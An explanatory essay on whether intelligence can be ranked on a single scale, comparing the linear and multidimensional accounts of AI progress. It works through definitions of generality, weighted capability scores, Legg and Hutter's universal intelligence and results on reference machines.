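# Is intelligence one-dimensional? Linear and multidimensional accounts of AI progress

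## What does it mean to treat intelligence as one-dimensional?

People often talk about intelligence as a quantity that a mind has more or less of. Mice are smarter than worms, dogs smarter than mice, chimpanzees smarter than dogs, and humans smarter than chimpanzees. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) put machines on the same scale and describe progress as movement up it. Narrow systems that do one job, such as playing chess, are near the bottom, followed by machines about as intelligent as a person and then machines far more intelligent than any person. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model of intelligence, the view that one could rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent.

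Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the one-dimensional model. On their multidimensional account, intelligence consists of many abilities, and summarising them in a single number requires arbitrary choices about which abilities to count and how much weight to give each. A bat, a chess program and a lawyer are good at different things, and there may be no answer to which of them is smartest.

The dispute matters for AI because the abilities of current systems are so uneven. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent AI feats that include producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and discovering nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that AI systems struggle with manual dexterity and with reliably interpreting everyday visual scenes. Anyone who ranks such systems on one scale has to decide where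 to place this mix of strengths and weaknesses.

### The ladder and its sources

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. His definition requires the machine to outperform people at each intellectual activity, without placing either on a scale of intelligence.

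In 2005, in passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described narrow AI, the lowest level on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence. Narrow AI performs a specific function that once required human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". Kurzweil expected AI to become less narrow as engineers combined more and more methods, until it was as flexible as people.

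In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and drew machine intelligence as a single rising curve. The curve starts below a human baseline and reaches rough parity with it. It later passes a point Bostrom calls the crossover, where, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains, most of the inputs to further growth come from the AI itself. The system then matches the combined intellect of humanity and finally reaches "strong superintelligence", far beyond that level.

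Kurzweil and Bostrom both recognized that machines and animals already beat people at particular things. Bostrom's examples are calculators and bats, which interpret sonar better than humans do. Such systems rank low because they cannot replace humans across the full range of tasks. The ladder therefore measures breadth below human level and performance above it. A chess program moves up by learning to do things other than chess, while a human-level machine moves up by getting better at what humans do. Putting breadth and performance on one axis is a choice, and a different choice would rank systems differently.

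The best-known picture of intelligence as a single scale comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He prefers a much longer scale, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all close together near the left end. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, and that the gap between either of them and a chimpanzee is far larger. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. They disagreed about positions on the scale, but neither questioned using a single scale.

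Some researchers still place AI systems on a single scale. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe a "continuum of machine intelligence". It runs from human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks, through superintelligence to a theoretical ideal they call Universal AI. They say a superintelligent system should be more capable than large organisations of humans, not just a single person.

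### Ranking is separate from speed

In the linear model, "linear" means that minds can be ordered along a line. The word misleadingly suggests steady progress, but the model doesn't specify how fast progress along the line is. Someone who predicts an exponential intelligence explosion is usually relying on the linear model. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, a graph of such growth plots intelligence against time, which requires intelligence to be a single ordered quantity.

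Forecasts of AI progress can predict very different speeds and still depend on the same one-dimensional scale of capability. In Bostrom's scenarios, the move from human level to superintelligence takes decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and perhaps only minutes in a fast one, but it passes the same milestones each time. Genewein and colleagues likewise consider several growth curves for capability. If each new gain in capability needs exponentially more effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms), then exponential growth in compute yields only steady growth in capability. If capability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially. If AI also speeds up AI research, growth could be faster still.

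Someone who treats intelligence as one-dimensional can still expect AI to improve at a steady rate. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that AI gains levels at a linear rate, because each additional level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Kelly printed the reply in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on the site The Technium. Conversely, a critic of the one-dimensional view can accept that machine translation, theorem proving and hacking are each improving very quickly, but deny that intelligence is a single thing with its own rate of improvement.

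### Profiles, dominance and kinds of scale

Suppose three AI systems take tests in translation, arithmetic and driving, each scored out of 100.

| System | Translation | Arithmetic | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 95 |

Each row is a **capability profile**, the list of how well a system does on each kind of task. **Generality** is the range of goals and environments in which a system can succeed, not how well it does in any one of them. A system with middling scores on a thousand kinds of task is more general than a flawless chess program.

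System A **dominates** system B if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Dominance gives "more intelligent" a clear meaning even if intelligence has many dimensions. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, illustrates this with baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the post's author because they are better at each skill.

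Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A translates better and C drives better. Dominance alone therefore gives only a **partial ranking**, which leaves some pairs unordered. Here, A ranks above B, but C can't be ranked against either. A **full ranking** puts every pair in order. To get one from the table, someone has to decide how much driving counts relative to translation. If all three tests count equally, A averages 63, C 62 and B 47. If driving counts double, C leads with 70 and A drops to 52.5. Changing the weights can reverse the order of A and C, but A stays above B as long as all the weights are positive.

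Even a full ranking doesn't show how far apart the ranked items are. Measuring those distances requires an **interval scale**, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. On the Celsius temperature scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter's disagreement over where to put Einstein was about distances, so it has a definite answer only if intelligence has an interval scale, or something close to one. Some forecasts depend on the answer. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes the reasoning that if the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is really short, AI will need little effort to cross it, and progress around human level will look very fast. The same page warns that cognitive performance is hard to put into parameters, and it uses no formal unit for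 the distance. Yudkowsky's own yardstick, similarity of brain design, doesn't measure performance, since two brains of nearly the same design might perform very differently.

The linear model as defined above requires only a rough full ranking, so it is a weaker claim than many of the forecasts people build on it.

### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of the ladder tend to mix the linear model with two other ideas. One is that AI must pass through a humanlike stage on its way to superintelligence. The other is that a single underlying ability causes success on many different tasks. Each of the three could be true while the other two were false.

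The decathlon's points table ranks any two athletes, although sprinting and putting the shot call on different physical abilities, and two athletes can reach the same total with quite different strengths. If minds had an agreed points table, the linear model would be true, even if no common ability lay behind the points. A machine could then pass the human total without resembling a human at any stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with a mountain: every climber who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but not every climber takes the same path. They grant that if there were one scale, AI would have to pass an overall human level on the way up, though it would not need a humanlike pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Their deeper objection is that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

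Suppose engineers could reach superintelligence only by copying a human brain into software and then improving the copy. Every superintelligent AI would start out humanlike, so the claim about a humanlike stage would be true. It would be true even if the brain consisted of separate mechanisms with no general ability behind them, and even if nobody could say whether an octopus is more intelligent than a crow.

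Machines could also share a common source of ability without falling into a single order of overall performance. They might owe all their skills to one powerful learning method but learn from different data, so that one becomes superb at chemistry and poor at driving, and another the reverse. A single ability would explain their success, yet their overall performance would have no natural order. Similarly, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) note in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that even if there is an optimal algorithm for intelligence, systems need not fall into a linear ranking, because different systems might be optimal under different limits on resources. They do derive a ranking of organisms by how closely each one implements the ideal algorithm, but that is a different measure from success at tasks.

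Psychologists' statistical candidate for the common ability in humans is the general factor, or *g*, the single dimension that accounts for most of what a set of tests has in common. Evidence for *g* in people covers only one species, so a ranking that includes bats and chatbots would need a further argument.

### Who rejected the linear model

Doubts about a single scale predate the current AI boom. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner argued that humans are predisposed to a variety of specific intellectual operations and lack an all-purpose mechanism. Kelly applied the objection to AI in 2017, writing that "intelligence is not a single dimension" and comparing the ladder of intelligence to the discredited ladder of evolution, on which fish rise into reptiles and reptiles into mammals. The philosopher Susan Schneider mainly criticises the idea of a humanlike stage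 in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, which was delivered as lectures in Lisbon in June 2024 and published in January 2026. Schneider uses "strict AGI" for AI whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's, and denies that superintelligence requires it. Schneider also writes of AI getting smarter, which is compatible with a single scale. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel extended Schneider's critique into an explicit attack on ranking intelligence along a single scale, though they say only that Schneider "might also be" rejecting such a ranking.

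### What depends on the choice

The two accounts lead people to interpret the same evidence differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if intelligence were one-dimensional, an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, a blunder no human would make, could be shown to be nowhere near human level. On their own account, the mistake shows a blind spot, comparable to the human weakness for optical illusions. The linear inference, as they present it, also needs the premise that a higher-ranked mind does better at every task. A ranking alone does not imply this, since a decathlon champion can come last in the high jump. But people do reason this way, and they make the same inference in the other direction when they conclude that a language model has broad, humanlike ability because it scores above the human average on an IQ test.

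Oldenburg and colleagues describe similar splits in AI research between "realists", who think intelligence is one universal capacity, and "pluralists", who think it is many. Realists tend to see a system's failures as engineering problems that more data or scale will fix, and to combine test results from many domains into one score. Pluralists see the failures as a fundamental mismatch between system and task, and want a separate evaluation for each domain. Pluralists in this sense go further than the multidimensional account, because they consider comparisons of intelligence between different systems impossible or meaningless. The multidimensional account still allows us to say that system A in the table above is better than system B, because A dominates B.

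Under the linear model, AGI looks like a threshold that a system either has or has not reached. Without a single scale, one has to ask which tasks a system can do, in which environments, and how broad its range must be for the purpose at hand. Princeton CITP expects that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, rather than at a single moment. Schneider warns that someone who waits for a machine that resembles a human before worrying about superintelligence may miss the development of a very capable system that never resembles one.

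## Is general intelligence a matter of degree, and relative to what?

Defenders of the multidimensional account need a way to call one mind more general than another without placing both on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and generality is the breadth of that capacity. A thermostat would have very little intelligence and almost no generality, since it uses one kind of information to reach one goal. A person who can cook, argue in court and find the way home through an unfamiliar city has a good deal of generality.

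### Achieving goals and learning to achieve them

This definition has a well-known predecessor by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. The common features were that intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with an environment, is related to the agent's success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A recent comparison, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), places their definition among those closest to consensus.

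Legg and Hutter include breadth in their definition of intelligence, so they would count a flawless chess program as having little intelligence. For Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the program has a high capacity for one goal but little generality. Legg and Hutter also turned their definition into a formula that yields a single score, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel think is impossible without arbitrary choices.

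Neither definition depends on how a system came by its abilities. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that developers can give a program skill by writing the solution into it, or by supplying practice data until it has met nearly every situation it will face. Given unlimited examples, even a table that stores past situations and looks up the nearest match could master any video game. Chollet gives a real example in OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found strategies that reliably defeated it.

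Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks, with respect to its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the practice it gets) and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks (roughly, how far the new situations depart from the practised ones). Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and end up playing fifty board games equally well, but one needed an afternoon per game and the other a thousand years of simulated play. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure, even though the two are equally skilled at those games.

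Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that their definition also covers learning, since a system need not succeed on its first attempt. That works only if there is a stated limit on how long a system may take. If systems have a thousand years to learn each game, the slow learner succeeds just as the fast one does.

### Why generality comes in degrees

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is short:

1. Even the simplest thing that uses information to pursue a goal succeeds in some environments.
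2. No finite thing can achieve every possible goal in every possible environment.
3. So every real system falls somewhere between no generality and complete generality.
4. Where it falls depends on which goals and environments one counts.

Step 2 seems correct. In Yudkowsky's example, from the entry *general intelligence* on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, someone scrambles a long random string with a one-way function and builds a tiny agent that stores the original string. If the function is secure, no other agent that fits inside the physical universe can recover the string, however intelligent it is, except by looking inside the tiny agent or tricking it. Majumdar (2026) adds in *The Relativity of AGI* that an unrestricted set of tasks would include problems that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop running.

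Step 3 is weaker than it may sound, because even if all systems lie between two extremes, there could be a huge gap in the middle.

Majumdar makes step 4 precise. A task consists of an environment and a rule for scoring what happens in it. A system's generality is its expected score on tasks that occur with stated frequencies, within a stated budget of computation, memory, practice, time and tools. Suppose a system scores 0.9 at translation and 0.2 at driving. If 80% of the tasks are translation and the rest are driving, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If 80% are driving and the rest are translation, it is 0.34. If a system must score at least 0.5 to count as general, this one qualifies with the first mix of tasks but not the second.

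Majumdar's proof uses extreme mixes of tasks that put all the weight on a single task, which the system does either well or badly. The theorem shows that "this system is general" is an incomplete claim until someone states the mix, but a single task is not a range, so it leaves open whether sensible mixes would give very different results. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can overturn a verdict of generality, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If a system may fail on 10% of tasks and still count as general, the proof has to change more than 10% of the mix.

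### Deep seas, deserts and chess tournaments

Humans can achieve their goals in only a few places. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a person moved to the deep sea, interstellar space or the centre of a star would quickly fail at almost all their plans. They imagine AI systems failing in unsuitable settings too, such as a server that runs a language model, left in the desert without power, or a self-driving car entered in a chess tournament. Taking these failures to show a lack of general intelligence could be as unfair as a dolphin blaming humans for their poor skills in the water.

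The comparison works better for some of these cases than for others. A server without power processes no information, so leaving it in the desert doesn't test its intelligence. In the deep sea, a person's body fails before thinking can help. But the car has power and a working camera, and it still cannot find a legal move with the board in plain view. That is a limit on what it can do with information, so it counts against the car's generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel more or less grant this when they call chess machines and self-driving cars narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

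The deep-sea case has another weakness, because whether the deep sea falls within the human range depends on what the human may bring along. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss falcons and whales in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can descend for miles, but humans have flown faster and dived deeper in metal craft of their own design. An industrial society with decades to prepare can reach depths that a swimmer with one breath cannot. Majumdar's budget therefore matters as much as the list of tasks.

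Anyone setting a budget also has to specify whose work counts. If engineers installed a chess program in the car, the car would do well at the tournament. Chollet would credit the engineers, because they handled the new problem.

### The human yardstick

People typically set the range by reference to humans, as the usual definition of AGI does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this standard vague, shifting and arguably unprincipled.

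The standard for machine intelligence shifts because people tend to drop a test once machines pass it, as happened with chess. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly joked, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Chollet has a good explanation for this. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn much else. A machine can reach the same level using methods that are useless for anything else. On this reading, people always wanted a broad ability to learn, and found out that chess was a poor test of it in machines. This answers part of the complaint about shifting standards, but leaves open which test to use next.

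The vagueness is harder to remove. Humans differ in education, culture and access to tools, and Majumdar notes that there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare a machine with "a human". Even with a list, we would have to decide how much each task counts. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that human-level intelligence is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that measuring general intelligence by a human standard is anthropocentric. Apes presumably have some general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so they ask why apes aren't the standard for AGI. Every intelligent system finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible, and a human standard gives most weight to what humans happen to do well. People pick up language with ease but struggle with abstract logic, hold very little in working memory and cannot do two demanding things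 at once.

As evidence, Chollet cites experiments in which people were shown a small number of points on a map. They quickly found a nearly shortest route through all of them, but when asked for the longest route, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look similar, but only finding the shortest route resembles the navigation that human brains evolved to do.

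*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) goes further and denies that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Much of the disagreement is about whether to assume unlimited resources. With unlimited time and memory, even a cheap laptop could compute anything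 computable, so that assumption tells us little about humans.

Even Yudkowsky, who thinks general intelligence is real and important, warns against equating it with human-level intelligence. Human brains have specialized abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting other people. An AI without those abilities might learn a very wide variety of subjects and still have a weaker mind than a human.

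### When the purpose is human

A human-centred range can still be legitimate. Chollet agrees that human intelligence is highly specialised but concludes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary". Any measurement of intelligence needs a scope, and he thinks the tasks that matter to humans are the only scope people can currently assess meaningfully. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also allow a human-centred range, because they make general intelligence relative to the goals and environments "of interest". For an employer who wants to know whether a system can replace an accountant, these would include accounting but not echolocation.

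Replacing human work is a common purpose in the AI literature. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote in 2005 that a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people get paid for, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a reasonable purpose, and stating it largely answers the charge of anthropocentrism. Much of the vagueness remains, however, because paid work changes from year to year and one could weight jobs by wages, hours or the number of people who do them.

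It is a mistake to apply a verdict about general intelligence beyond the purpose it was made for. A system that cannot replace an office worker might still do something important that no human can. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They would replace AGI as the goal of AI research with the ability to adapt quickly to any task humans can do and to useful tasks that humans can't. But they don't define "useful", so anyone who adopts their goal still has to choose a range of tasks.

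### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's wiki entry contains the best objection to overemphasizing degrees of generality. He considers the following argument a fallacy. Some small agents can solve problems that a superintelligence cannot, as with the scrambled string, so no intelligence is perfectly general, and there is only a continuum of agents that can solve more and more problems. It is therefore unremarkable that humans can learn so much more than chimpanzees, and there is no reason to expect a sharp jump in the generality of AI.

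The last step doesn't follow. Wealth is a continuum too, and a billionaire is still much richer than a bus driver. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they have learned to prove theorems and land probes on other planets, which none of their ancestors ever had to do. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that generality "admits of degrees" and insist only that some of the differences in degree are immense. They cite the algorithms behind AlphaGo as an intermediate case. AlphaGo was built for Go, but its algorithms could also play excellent chess and Atari games, while Deep Blue could play only chess.

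Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". This and their question about apes could leave a reader with the impression that humans and chimpanzees are about equally general, though they never say so. Can an account that makes generality relative to a range recognise the gap between humans and chimpanzees?

General intelligence can be a matter of degree even if it is relative to a range of tasks, as long as the ranking stays the same under most changes of range. In an invented list of 1,000 kinds of task, humans can learn 900 and chimpanzees 50, including 20 that humans can't, perhaps because they require life in the treetops. Humans can't learn everything chimpanzees can, but 870 tasks are open only to humans. For chimpanzees to rank higher, each of their 20 tasks would have to count more than 43 times as much as each of those 870. Someone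 could choose such weights, but it's hard to think of a purpose that would call for them.

A critic can reply that humans wrote the list. People have names for hundreds of school subjects and trades, but might count everything a chimpanzee does in a tree as "climbing". This is a fair worry about any count of tasks, but the examples of the falcon and the whale partly answer it. High-speed dives and life in the deep ocean come from other species' ways of life, and humans have managed to dive at high speed and enter the deep ocean, while falcons and whales have not taken up human activities to a comparable degree. Humans also moved into new environments before they had modern machinery. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes how they spread from the African savannah into deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands by working out clothing, shelter, farming and navigation.

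Groups achieved these feats, often over many generations. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that humans with computers, or humans in organisations, come closer to general intelligence than individual humans do. A person raised without teachers or tools would not build a submarine. Part of the gap between humans and other animals therefore reflects what human societies have accumulated, and its size depends on whether we compare individuals or whole species with everything they have made. The gap is large in both comparisons if we measure what each animal can learn when taught.

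The relativised account explains less about why the gap exists. Yudkowsky argues that tasks which look different share hidden subproblems. Steering a ship, forging iron and fighting with a spear all require fast control of movement with constant correction of errors, so a brain that improved at this would improve at all three. If a few such improvements separate humans from chimpanzees, an AI that acquired them might quickly become much more general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition is compatible with this explanation, because it concerns how widely a system succeeds and leaves the causes open. Their doubt that general intelligence is a unified phenomenon is harder to reconcile with it. Evolution never selected anyone for building rockets, so separate instincts are a poor explanation of why humans can build them. But several broadly useful abilities would explain it as well as a single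 one, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know how many there are.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, "with nothing in-between", and that the two kinds of system work in qualitatively different ways. Steps 1 and 2 above don't refute this. A mind might start working differently once some mechanism is in place, just as water warms gradually but boils at a definite point. But that would be a threshold in the mechanism, and the range of tasks a system can do would still vary on both sides of it.

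### Generality and reliability in place of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that researchers evaluate language models for generality instead of intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a good system handles many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability (stability), and that a real inner trait called intelligence causes success on those tasks (realism). They keep generality and drop the other two.

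Dhar and colleagues argue that intelligence tests predict too little. They compare models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work, and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that do better on the puzzles don't always do better in the votes. This is modest evidence, because voters may also reward a pleasant style. Dhar and colleagues also argue against realism, on the grounds that overlapping demands among tasks could explain why a system that does well on one often does well on another, without a common trait.

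Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its average score over tasks drawn from a stated distribution, much as Majumdar does. But two models may have the same average although one fails at random on easy tasks and the other fails only on the hardest. The second is more reliable, since its users can tell in advance where it will fail. To capture this difference, Dhar and colleagues plot a model's success rate against task difficulty, calculate how widely the successes spread along the difficulty axis, and use one divided by that spread as a second measure of generality.

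The second measure can give a weaker model a higher generality score than a stronger one that can do everything the weaker one can and much more. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The formula gives the first a generality of about 1.22 and the second about 0.11. The score is higher when a model's successes fall within a narrower band of difficulty, wherever that band ends. It is informative about reliability only for models with similar overall ability, so an evaluator would have to report the average score next to it.

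Evaluators who drop the word "intelligence" avoid an argument about hidden traits, but they still have to choose the tasks, decide how often each one appears, and say what makes one task harder than another. A model tested mostly on legal questions and a model tested mostly on household repairs could both score high for generality, but their scores would not be comparable.

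## Can all goals and environments be combined into one score?

An average over many tasks, like the one Majumdar uses to measure generality, depends on how much each task counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone can choose those weights well enough to measure intelligence with one number. They imagine a researcher whose model, Model X, divides cognition into types of task, weights each type, and combines a system's scores on all of them. Model X might put the system's intelligence at 3.56. But they argue that "there will always be a Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

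Arithmetic is enough to show that some other model gives a different result. It is much harder to prove that the other model is equally plausible, because that is a judgement about what intelligence is.

The argument is a problem for a single scale only if Model X and Model Y rank systems in a different order. Different scores alone would not matter much. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers show different numbers on almost any day, but both rank days by temperature in the same order.

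### A worked example

Suppose two AI systems and a human take four tests, each marked out of 100. The scores are invented. The last two columns give the averages under two sets of weights.

| | Maths | Coding | Visual puzzles | Physical tasks | Equal weights | Weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 58.75 | 73.75 |
| Human | 40 | 30 | 85 | 95 | 62.5 | 51 |
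| System C | 97 | 92 | 45 | 12 | 61.5 | 76.35 |

The human beats A if the weights are equal, but A wins easily if they favour maths and coding. A software company hiring staff might prefer the second set of weights, and an employer hiring for a building site would want a third set.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the tester divides and marks the tasks. Suppose the tester splits coding into writing new programs and repairing old ones, and everyone gets their original coding score on both. Five equal weights now put A ahead of the human, 65 to 56, although nobody's abilities have changed. A also wins, by 57.5 to 50.6, if the tester keeps the original four equal weights but marks physical tasks out of 50 instead of 100, halving everyone's score on them.

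Chilson and Schwitzgebel also allow for formulas that penalize very low scores, so that a system can't make up for a terrible result with a brilliant one. One multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which gives about 56 for the human, 47 for C and 43 for A. A stricter rule counts only the worst result and gives them 30, 12 and 10 respectively.

C beats A under all of these rules because it dominates A. A rule could reverse that order only by penalising a system for doing better at something.

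Even without dominance, people can agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. If everyone accepts that physical tasks deserve at least 42% of the total weight, the human scores higher than A however they divide the rest. If everyone gives maths and coding a combined weight of at least 61%, A scores higher. The ranking is open to dispute only if some reasonable weights favour the human and others favour A.

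### A score with principled weights

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, avoid drawing up a list of tasks by counting every environment that a computer could simulate. They turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into this formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
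- **μ** is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The rewards stand for the goal, so a chess environment would pay out for winning.
- **Σ** means that one adds up the results for every computable environment whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
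- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program for about a millionth.

The result, **universal intelligence**, is a single number for any agent. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test. The weights are meant to ensure that agents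 that expect simple patterns do well on average.

The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit easy regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter's longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), adds that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

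This is the best candidate for a non-arbitrary single score because its weights come from a general principle rather than a list of things humans care about, but that also limits its use. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. AIXI starts with no specific knowledge of Earth, so agents built with such knowledge do better here. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but those environments don't matter to a passenger.

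Nobody can calculate the score either, because no program can work out K for every environment. *Universal Intelligence* suggests replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. The C-Test, in which people continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j, already uses a measure of this kind. A practical version of universal intelligence therefore also requires choosing how much running time should count against a program, and a different choice changes the weights.

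### How much depends on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter call their measure "unbiased" and "objective". In the same paper, they say one weakness is that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents.

A reference machine is roughly a programming language. A game that takes one short command in one language might take a page of code in another, so it counts for more on the first machine. The difference is limited, because any universal machine can simulate any other by running a translator program. If the translators between two machines are 100 bits long, no environment's complexity differs by more than 100 bits between them. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight could still change by a factor of 2^100, or more than 10^30. Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple reference machine to another would have little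 effect for highly intelligent agents, but thought it could matter a good deal for agents less complex than the machine itself.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that there is no general limit on the effect. Their results concern **universal mixtures**, ways of weighting the environments that give each one some positive weight and whose weights add up to at most 1. Every reference machine supplies one. There is a version of AIXI for each mixture, namely the agent that scores highest under it. In a setting slightly broader than the 2006 formula, they prove the following:

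1. Take any mixture, the AIXI that is optimal for it, and any ε > 0. There is another universal mixture under which that same AIXI scores at most ε, while the highest attainable score is at least 1 − ε.
2. Take any computable policy (a rule for acting that a program could carry out) and any ε > 0. There is a universal mixture under which that policy scores within ε of the highest attainable score.

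By the second result, an agent that does nothing at all can be almost maximally intelligent.

The proof of the first result uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. It gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε over all environments in their old proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal mixture. If ε is 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

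For the second result, Leike and Hutter use a "dogmatic prior". It gives half the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The best strategy is then to follow the policy unless the expected future reward from doing so is already very low.

They also describe a machine on which every agent gets the same score, provided that rewards after a fixed number of steps don't count. Each of the machine's programs begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, so the agent's choices make no difference to its average score across all the programs.

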